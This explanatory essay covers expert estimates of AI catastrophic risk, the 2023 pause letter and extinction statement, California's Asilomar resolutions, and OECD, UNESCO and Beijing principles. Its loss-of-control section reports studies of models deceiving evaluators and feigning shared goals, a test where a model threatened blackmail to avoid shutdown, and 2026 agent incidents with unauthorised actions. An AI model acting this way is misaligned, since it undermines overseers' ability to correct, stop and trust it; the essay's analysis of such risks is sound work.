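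Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. He told *Scientific American* that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared an AI apocalypse. The researchers kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting only worried people, and their checks found no large bias in who responded, but neither of these addresses his objection to the questions.

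For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used an open question to ask AI researchers which one thing about AI most worried them. They ran the survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Only 3 percent named existential risk. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, a separate category that overlaps with fears about extinction. Malicious use came first with about 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

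O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term risk. It does correct the picture of what occupies researchers, but it doesn't contradict the 5 percent median. A person can think there is a one in twenty chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Malicious use, the most common answer, could also include catastrophic uses such as engineered viruses. In the AI Impacts survey, 73 percent of respondents thought the possibility of dangerous groups using AI to make such tools deserved substantial or extreme concern.

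The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical extinction question from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, three times that of the AI researchers. These respondents had chosen to attend, so they were not a random sample.

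The most detailed recent study is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to institutions.

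If organisations and governments continued as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of reaching that level. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, both fell to about 12 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

The definition of catastrophe explains some of these startling numbers. A $100 billion loss that killed nobody would count, which is why environmental harm and unemployment also appear among the catastrophic risks. The figures can't be added together, because one disaster might fall into several categories. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which tend to be the ones that worry them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

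In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive died within five years. That is roughly 800 million deaths, or 800 times the Delphi threshold. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the median estimates were 1 percent and 10 percent.

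The same panel thought a smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, was 70 percent. A legislator who hears only that "experts expect an AI catastrophe" cannot tell whether they mean 50 deaths or 800 million.

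### How much preparation a probability justifies

Under Asilomar principle 21, effort should be proportional to expected impact, so the probability matters a great deal. Take the loss of all eight billion people now alive, ignoring future generations:

5% × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000 expected deaths

0.1% × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

0.001% × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths

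Spread over a century, these come to four million, 80,000 and 800 expected deaths a year. At 5 percent, extinction from AI would be among the world's most urgent problems. At 0.001 percent, it would rank behind many ordinary hazards but still deserve some attention. The effort the risk justifies varies by a factor of 5,000, although the loss would be the same in every case.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses this kind of reasoning to estimate how much spending is justified. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading that sum over twenty years gives a budget of about 5 percent of GDP a year.

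That figure depends on how much of the risk the money removes. If spending 5 percent of GDP removed only a tenth of the risk, it would cost about ten times what it was worth. Jones therefore built a model that varies the assumptions, and found that in most scenarios spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight given to future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

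The comparison with Covid is useful for scale, but the 1 percent risk from AI is an assumption, while doctors could count Covid deaths. At 0.001 percent, the same method gives $100 per person, or about $1.7 billion a year for the United States over two decades, which would still pay for a lot of testing and research. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks without any appeal to the distant future.

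Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too poorly grounded to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit from well-tested physics. There is no record of past extinctions caused by AI and no tested theory that predicts them, so the percentages are opinions expressed as numbers. *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, recommends their book *AI Snake Oil* as its favourite case for scepticism, but notes that they are excited about many uses of the technology.

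The survey results support this objection. If a change of wording can double the median estimate, and a different way of asking can shift estimates by a factor of a million, then Jones's calculation could justify almost any budget, depending on the estimate used. But the objection also applies to low estimates, so it can't show that the risk is negligible.

One reply is that laws can depend on what models can be shown to do. A legislature could require developers to test whether a new model substantially helps a novice make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if it does. A legislator who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and one who puts it at 0.001 percent could both vote for that. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) similarly recommends focusing on existing systems and "their immediate successors" while taking precautions against dangers that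 have not yet appeared.

This reply is mostly convincing, but it still requires judgements about probability. Someone has to choose which capabilities to test for, and nobody would pay to test for a danger they thought impossible. The approach also assumes that a test will reveal the capability before it does harm, and that assumption becomes less reliable as progress speeds up.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

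Many people first encountered these arguments in 2023, through two short public texts. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. During the pause, developers and outside experts would agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit.

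The institute quoted Asilomar principle 20 and complained that "this level of planning and management is not happening". It then went well beyond the principle, saying that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive, and that protocols must make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That puts the burden of proof on the developer. In a footnote, the institute cited the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent for this standard, but those principles are not binding and only rule out "unreasonable" safety risks.

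The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. Besides the pause, the letter proposed a range of government measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm. People could support several of these measures without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

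Prominent signatories included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Elon Musk, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Selman, Soares and Yampolskiy, who had discussed the Asilomar principles with Conn, also signed. A few researchers at Google DeepMind signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories were not among the prominent names, and no leading developer paused. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by early May 2023, and its *FLI Open Letters* page lists 31,810.

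The second text was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May. It said that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

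The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. According to the statement, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct text would show how many experts shared that concern. But the short text committed nobody to anything, so an executive could sign it and keep training larger models, which the pause letter would have ruled out. Signatures from the people building the technology are still some evidence that the risk is serious, though sceptics suspected that describing the technology as powerful enough to end the world also helped to advertise it.

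Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, signed the statement. *Big bang, low bar* records that existential risk from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the first AI safety summit that November. A committee of the UK House of Lords was more cautious in its conclusions than the signatories. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, but would not rule out catastrophe because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and there were no early-warning indicators.

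Governments have since acted on narrower concerns. On 12 June 2026 the United States suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under an export-control directive. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had just estimated a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive was not such a restriction, because both models had already been released.

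### The objection about present harms

The pause letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes the paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, published their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributes the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulation to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

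This contains two separate claims. The first is that describing AI as an uncontrollable mind makes it easier to overlook the companies' own decisions. The second is that talk of a future doomsday draws attention away from the risks AI poses today. *Nature*'s editors made this second claim in June 2023, when they urged people to stop such talk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point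 on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which remained higher than concern about extinction throughout. One experiment found a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, but the next, larger experiment did not reproduce it.

However, reading five headlines is very different from allocating a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. These questions matter more to the critics' case, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a small agency can investigate both. Brookings argued in 2025 that researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on nearer-term harms.

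Efforts to address present harms and catastrophic risk compete more over some policies than others. A legislature that funds research on superintelligence has less money for investigating biased hiring software. But an essay in *TIME* points out that audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also detect AI systems that copy themselves or subvert human control. The Future of Life Institute partly accommodated its critics in October 2023, when it joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

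### Evidence of loss of control and the incidents of 2026

When the pause letter appeared, the case that people could lose control of AI was largely theoretical. Researchers have since run many experiments, and Uuk and colleagues reviewed nineteen of them. The reviewers looked for eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

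The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments and several independent demonstrations of models that concealed their aims or pretended to share their developers' goals. The two studies of self-copying contradicted each other. No study earned the top mark for realism, and none met the standard for firmly concluding that a property was present.

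In tests that Anthropic published alongside its Claude 4 models in 2025, a model sometimes threatened to reveal a fictional man's extramarital affair if he shut it down. The tests show that a model can produce blackmail when a scenario leads towards it, but because the scenario was artificial, they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

The review found that the evidence weighed slightly against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and whether they are being tested. This is hard to reconcile with the review's other findings, because Uuk and colleagues also hold that a model must recognise an evaluation to deceive the evaluator. Either the demonstrations of deception are less impressive than they look, or the tests of awareness are poor. The second seems more likely, since the finding on awareness was the most sensitive to how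 strictly the reviewers scored.

Two of the reviewers, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on this risk for a decade. The review also favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results. Both facts make its modest verdict more credible. But the review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so it may understate what current ones can do. Better evidence on the most dangerous abilities may never come, because a fully realistic test could itself cause the harm. This is part of what policymakers call the evidence dilemma.

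The July 2026 incidents that Schwab and colleagues describe had some of the realism that the experiments lacked, because the AI agents acted against real systems and people. Specialists, who had more reason than most users to expect trouble, were supervising the agents at the time, so developers can no longer assume that competent supervision will keep an agent within its task.

None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. They were failures of control because agents did things nobody had authorised, but that does not mean the agents sought power or would have resisted being stopped. An agent can overstep its limits because doing so helps it finish the task, as the racing program did when it circled for points. The UK AI Security Institute's ten test runs are too few to estimate how often this happens in everyday use, particularly since several events in one run may have had the same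 cause.

The incidents therefore strengthen the claim that AI systems pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend, but they add much less to the claim that the damage could be irreversible. Evidence for the second claim would be an agent that kept working against its operators after they tried to stop it, or one that caused harm they could not contain.

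## Legislatures that endorsed the Asilomar principles

In 2018, eight years before the incidents of July 2026, both houses of California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting all 23 Asilomar principles, including the five on longer-term issues. In 2023 the lower house voted for almost the same text again. The resolutions reprint the whole list, so the legislators certainly had its wording in front of them, but it is much less clear whether they meant to act on it.

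### What a concurrent resolution does

California's legislature endorsed the principles by concurrent resolution, a measure that both houses must adopt and that states a position, requests action or settles the houses' own affairs. Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature* explains that such a resolution has no force of law and does not go to the governor for signature. This follows from a clause of the state constitution, quoted in California Globe's *Does a Legislative Resolution Prevail Over a Statute?*, under which the Legislature "may make no law except by statute" and can enact a statute only by passing a bill. The Legislature's joint rules treat concurrent resolutions like bills in most respects, but not under that clause, and require only one formal reading in each house.

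The vote to endorse the Asilomar principles did not make them legally binding on companies or give any agency the power to question a company that broke them.

Such resolutions are also common. Micheli (2024), in *How Often Does the Legislature Express Its Opinion?*, counted 786 resolutions of all types in the 2017–18 session, or more than seven a week. Of these, 286 were concurrent resolutions from the Assembly, the lower house. Capitol Weekly cites a 2019 example that recognised Infrastructure Week and urged Californians to join in with "appropriate events and commemorations".

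### ACR 215 in 2018

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. In Nick-Kearney's *Kiley*, an interview for the news site Techwire, he said that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area" and that the Legislature had so far considered AI only narrowly. One of the Asilomar principles calls for exchange between researchers and policymakers, and Kiley described his resolution as a way to begin that exchange. *Kiley* names the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as early backers of the principles.

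LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) lists 72 co-authors from both parties. Together with Kiley, they made up more than half of the Legislature's 120 members. The co-authors included Rob Bonta, later California's attorney general, and Jay Obernolte, later a member of Congress. Their support is weak evidence that the Asilomar principles influenced later AI policy, because when most of a legislature signs a text, some of the signatories will probably later work on the subject whether or not the text influenced them.

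Nobody voted against the resolution in any recorded vote. The Assembly's privacy committee approved it 10 to 0 and the Senate's judiciary committee 5 to 0, with two members not voting. The full Senate adopted it 39 to 0 on 30 August. LegiScan has no roll call for the Assembly floor, where members may have adopted it by voice vote.

The final text of the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is mostly a preamble about the progress of AI, the 2017 meeting and the principles. Only the last two sentences are operative. In the first, the Legislature endorses the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for making public policy about it. In the second, it directs the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author, and the resolution contains no instructions for anyone else.

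The phrase "guiding values" covers both AI development and public policy. A resolution could only encourage the companies and researchers who develop AI. Legislators could have gone further on public policy, which they make themselves, because the two houses also use resolutions to adopt their internal rules. For example, they could have required committee staff to report whether each AI bill matched the effort spent on a risk to its expected impact, as principle 21 recommends. This would have created no duty for companies, but it would have made the principle a regular part of lawmaking.

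The day after the Senate vote, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation" and called this historic. The word "legislation" overstated a measure that made no law, though the institute acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". In the same announcement, Kiley mentioned long-term planning but not catastrophe, and said the endorsement would help reinforce California's competitive edge in AI and spread its benefits widely.

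### ACR 96 and its disputed fate

Josh Hoover, another Republican in the Assembly, introduced ACR 96 on 12 June 2023. It was almost identical to ACR 215 apart from a higher count of signatories. The public debate had changed a good deal by then. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction less than two weeks earlier.

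| Stage | ACR 215 (2018) | ACR 96 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | 10–0 |
| Assembly floor | Adopted, no tally listed | 74–0 |
| Senate judiciary committee | 5–0 | Received it on 23 August 2023, no vote |
| Senate floor | 39–0 | No vote |
| Result | Adopted, Resolution Chapter 206 | Failed |

LegiScan's *Votes* (2023) shows that the Assembly passed ACR 96 on the consent calendar, a list of measures that members expect to be uncontroversial and approve together without debate. The vote was therefore less significant than the tally suggests. Six of the 80 members were absent.

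California's ACR 96 did not pass, although AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. A concurrent resolution needs the approval of both houses, and the Senate never voted on this one. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), which takes its data from the Legislature's website, shows no action after the referral to the Senate's judiciary committee, and CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) gives the status as "Failed". The two-year session ended on 30 November 2024, so AGORA may have mistaken the date unfinished measures lapsed for the date this one passed.

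The senators did not reject the principles either, and the record contains no reason for their inaction. The same committee had approved nearly the same words in 2018, so the senators may have seen no need to endorse them again.

The Legislature was still willing to endorse lists of AI principles. LegiScan's *CA SCR17* (2023) records that another resolution completed its passage on 23 August 2023, the same day ACR 96 went to the judiciary committee. It supported the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which deals mainly with present harms such as algorithmic discrimination and the misuse of personal data. The two lists have different priorities, but a legislator could support both because neither resolution committed any money or staff.

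### How the committee's staff read the principles

Before the vote on ACR 96, legislators received a staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). After quoting the extinction statement of 30 May, the analyst writes that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" described in that statement. But one page earlier, the analysis reprints principle 21, which names "catastrophic or existential risks".

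The resolution called for planning for existential risk, among other dangers, but a legislator who relied on the analyst's sentence would have thought the resolution did not cover it. The analyst may have meant only that the resolution was not a response to the statement, or that it set out no particular plan for preventing extinction, both of which are true.

The rest of the analysis suggests that the staff valued the principles for other reasons. To support the measure, it quotes comments on manipulated democracies, mass unemployment and the exploitation of children from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful technology. It suggests using the principles in decisions about facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decision tools. It also describes four other bills from 2023 as related. These would have set up inventories,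 offices, working groups or rules for AI and automated decisions, and none was about catastrophic risk.

The analyst also told legislators that the principles put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits. Several principles call for sharing AI's benefits broadly, but none mentions profits. Hoover promised fairness, safety, privacy and accountability in a statement. Legislators therefore had several reasons unrelated to advanced AI to support the resolution, and the vote doesn't show which reasons mattered.

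### What a unanimous vote is worth

In 2018 concern about superintelligence was still unusual in politics, and a politician might reasonably have worried about looking foolish. Dozens of legislators from both parties nevertheless found the wording acceptable and endorsed a resolution that discussed it. Later sponsors of AI bills could cite this as a precedent, which may be the resolution's most useful effect.

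Support for any single principle is much harder to infer, because legislators had to accept or reject all 23 together. A legislator who cared about privacy and thought existential risk was nonsense could still vote yes, since accepting the longer-term principles would have no downside for them.

The committee analysis of ACR 96 lists no registered opposition, as one would expect of a text that imposes no duties, fees or penalties on companies. More surprisingly, it lists no registered support, even from the Future of Life Institute, whose principles the resolution endorsed. The institute may have been busy campaigning for a pause, or it may have seen little to gain from a second endorsement.

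In May 2023, California legislators introduced AJR 6, a joint resolution, which is the form the state's legislature uses to address the federal government. Its text, reproduced in CalMatters (2023), cites Asilomar principle 20 and repeats much of the pause letter almost word for word. It would have urged the federal government to impose the letter's proposed pause of at least six months. The Assembly's privacy committee received AJR 6 on 11 May and took no further recorded action on it, but two months later approved ACR 96 with no votes against.

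AJR 6 would not have bound any company, so legal force cannot explain why it stalled while the other resolution advanced. But it proposed a specific action that would have hurt some of California's most valuable firms if the federal government had agreed. Legislators who all supported planning in proportion to risk might have disagreed sharply about whether the risk justified a pause. Two resolutions are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes, since members may also have disliked AJR 6's alarmed language or doubted that the federal government would act. Still, the contrast fits the view that the Asilomar principles won such wide support partly because they left the hard decisions open.

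Votes on binding duties, such as those in California's SB 53 of 2025, are better evidence of how seriously legislators take the danger than votes to endorse principles. Binding duties can burden companies, and a legislator who votes yes has to accept that burden.

### Vermont's H.410

Vermont's H.410, a bill to create an AI commission, tested whether the ideas behind the principles could shape a statute. Members of the state's House introduced it in March 2021. In testimony that year, the Future of Life Institute asked that the commission expect AI systems to become increasingly powerful and general.

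This request went beyond capability caution, which is compatible with thinking that progress might stop next year. A commission that expected more general systems would have had a reason to prepare for them before any arrived. The institute was also asking for this expectation to guide a public body with ongoing work, so the expectation would have had more practical effect than the resolution in California.

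Representative Lucy Rogers gave the institute an opportunity to influence the bill by asking for specific comments on a later draft. Brown and Gutierrez (2022) replied on the institute's behalf in January 2022 with *Comments on Draft 1.4*. Their memorandum begins with a much more immediate matter, the requirements for an inventory of the automated decision systems the state uses.

But the bill drew more on a state task force on AI than on the institute. *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement from the Vermont public-interest group VPIRG, quotes the lead sponsor, Brian Cina, as saying that the bill addressed many of the task force's recommendations. The task force worked from 2018 to 2020, before the institute testified. The House passed the bill unanimously when it still provided for a commission.

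In April 2022, a draft from the Vermont Senate Committee on Government Operations (2022) proposed replacing the bill's entire text. The House accepted the Senate's amendment in May, and the governor signed the bill on 24 May, according to Open States' *H 410* (2022). Instead of an AI commission, the final law creates a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's information technology, according to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *Act No. 132 (H.410)* (2022).

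According to its title, the law covers "the use and oversight of artificial intelligence in State government". That is much narrower than the institute's concern, which was how capable AI would become in general. The law's subject would include a simple program that a Vermont agency used to sort benefit claims, but not a far more capable model that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the state itself built, bought or used that model. The Division's staff can still consider future capabilities when they review the state's own systems, but their main task is to oversee the AI that the state government uses, however capable it is.

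## The OECD, UNESCO and Beijing principles

Between California's two resolutions, governments and research institutes elsewhere wrote their own AI principles. Two of the best-known lists appeared in May 2019. OECD governments adopted the first on 22 May, and a group of Chinese research institutes released the second, the Beijing AI Principles, on 25 May. The OECD's list has more visibly influenced legislation, but only the Beijing list mentions artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

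### Two lists from May 2019

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times to work out its scope, and an OECD committee then turned their final document into a draft for ministers. The recommendation is not binding, but the OECD expects countries that sign up to do their best to carry it out.

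Under OECD principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The lifecycle starts with planning and design, so a developer that considers safety only after release does not follow the principle.

In the preamble to the OECD principles, the governments recognise that future AI applications and their implications "may be hard to foresee". They conclude only that people need to be able to trust AI systems if they are to adopt them. The Asilomar drafters had started from a similar thought and concluded that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI's capabilities.

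The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng and colleagues, 2019) are fifteen short principles on research, use and governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The last principle, "Long-term Planning", encourages "continuous research on the potential risks" of AGI and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. Other principles call for developers to keep making AI systems more controllable and for international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race".

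The Beijing principle is weaker than Asilomar principle 21. It encourages research into the most extreme systems but does not explain what a strategic design would involve or how much effort it deserves. It still fits well with capability caution, because there would be little point in studying the risks of superintelligence if superintelligence were impossible.

TechNode's comparison *Beijing AI Principles* (June 2019) called the OECD's list "bland" and credited the Beijing drafters with acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It also criticized them for providing no concrete steps for putting their principles into practice.

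The lists probably differ in large part because of who wrote them. According to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), the organisations behind the Beijing list included Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Academy of Sciences and an industry league with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among its members. Researchers who already took superintelligence seriously could mention it without having to persuade dozens of finance and industry ministries. Its authorship also makes the list poor evidence of what the Chinese government thought in 2019.

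### Override, proportionality and human oversight

OECD governments revised their AI recommendation in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. They added a paragraph to principle 1.4 saying that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The condition is broad, since an AI agent that switched off its own activity log would meet it even if it had hurt nobody. But the mechanisms for doing this need only be in place "as appropriate", and the OECD did not specify who decides what is appropriate.

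A company that runs a model on its own servers can override, repair or decommission it, but one that has published the model's weights cannot decommission the downloaded copies. The OECD did not address this problem, and elsewhere in the recommendation it suggests that governments encourage investment in open-source tools. The new paragraph also works only if the system can't get around the mechanism, which people who worry about loss of control doubt.

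UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed human control earlier and in more detail. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* reports that all 193 member states, including China, adopted its text in November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member at the time. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is voluntary for states.

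One of these provisions is about proportionality, in a sense UNESCO borrowed from human rights law, where the means must not exceed what a legitimate aim requires. The Asilomar principles instead call for effort in proportion to risk. A school may legitimately want to prevent cheating, for example, but software that films pupils' bedrooms all day would go much further than necessary. UNESCO adds that the chosen method must respect human rights, suit its context and have a rigorous scientific basis.

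The recommendation also states that AI systems "should not be used" for social scoring or mass surveillance, but it sets no penalty for doing so. Several of the governments that adopted it already ran large surveillance programmes.

UNESCO's members agreed that "final human determination should apply" to decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. People may hand control to an AI system in limited contexts because it does a job better, but a person or an organisation must always remain responsible for the result. Human oversight includes oversight by the public as well as by the individual who operates the system.

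### Do the general duties cover catastrophe?

Neither the OECD's principles nor UNESCO's mention catastrophic risk or human extinction, but some of their general duties would still apply. A company that released a model able to give an amateur decisive help in making a biological weapon would go against the OECD's principle 1.4, because the misuse is foreseeable and the security risk is surely unreasonable. If the company had never tested the model for this ability, it would also go against principle 1.5, which calls for systematic risk management in every phase of a system's life.

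UNESCO's wording is stricter. Where "any harm to human beings" is possible, however remotely, UNESCO says there should be procedures for risk assessment and measures to "preclude" the harm. But because this duty covers every possible harm, from an engineered pandemic to an app that gives a few users bad dietary advice, it doesn't help a developer decide which to deal with first.

UNESCO's requirement for a final human decision protects people from letting a machine make an irreversible choice. It is less useful against someone using AI to build a weapon, because that person has already decided to build it, and the decision to release the model is also made by humans. The rule does nothing about terrible choices that people make with a machine's help.

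The rule is more relevant to loss of control, as is the OECD's paragraph on overriding systems. But UNESCO's members seem to have had a different long-term concern in mind. Their text warns that AI could eventually challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", with effects on dignity, autonomy and how people understand themselves. These are serious concerns, but they assume that humanity survives.

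The general wording covers much of catastrophic risk but gives it no priority. The OECD's examples of risks are harmful bias, threats to human rights (including safety, security and privacy) and threats to labour and intellectual property rights. The list is not exhaustive, but an official who used it as a checklist would have little reason to ask whether a model could help to kill a million people.

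### What the reviews of AI principles found

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded the content of 84 guideline documents from around the world for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and identified eleven broad principles. None appeared in every document, but transparency, fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. Existential risk was not one of the eleven, though the researchers could have coded a passage about it under the avoidance of harm.

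Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and found that accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in roughly 80 percent. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues studied 36 prominent documents, including the Asilomar, OECD and Beijing lists, for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They sorted the contents into eight themes and found fairness in every document. About a third of the documents called for attention to long-term effects. That category also includes gradual changes to work or democracy, so the share that dealt with human survival must have been smaller.

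These figures show how often a topic appeared, which is a poor measure of how much the drafters cared about it. The three samples also overlap, and drafters copied from each other, so a topic missing from a few early lists could easily be missing from dozens of later ones.

One explanation for why AI principles rarely mention existential risk is that international texts need agreement between states. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction can object to a sentence about it, while hardly anyone objects to fairness. The contrast between the OECD and Beijing lists fits this explanation. But the need for agreement between states can't explain why so many companies and professional bodies, which needed no government's consent, also left the subject out.

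The priority of documented harms explains those better. The drafters had plenty of evidence of biased algorithms and privacy violations and none of an AI catastrophe, so they could reasonably have thought that a list should start with what was already hurting people. Hagendorff suggested a less flattering reason, that the most popular principles tend to be those for which engineers can devise a technical fix. A company can measure a gap in error rates between two groups and reduce it, but in 2019 it had no comparable test for whether a future system would resist control.

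Timing may also be part of the explanation, since all three reviews cover documents from before ChatGPT, but it can't be the whole explanation. States did later agree to mention catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China signed. But when the OECD's governments revised their recommendation six months later, they strengthened its provisions on human control and still did not add catastrophe to its examples of risk.

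### Mittelstadt's objection and the OECD's definition

Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, doubted that the content of these lists of principles mattered much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argued that principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, belong to a profession with a long history of norms, have tested ways of turning principles into practice, and can lose their licence if they break the rules. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. Their first duty is to their employer, and they don't need a licence to work.

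He also warned that agreement on a vague principle can conceal disagreement about what it requires. For example, the Asilomar signatories supported capability caution for conflicting reasons.

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) contains perhaps the best reply. Seger accepts that principles are a poor starting point for detailed rules, because many different rules are compatible with them. She argues that their main value is cultural. Researchers who keep encountering a principle come to regard it as a normal part of their work, which affects what they notice and what they are willing to defend to a manager. This is plausible but hard to test, and a company under commercial pressure can override its employees' sense of what is normal.

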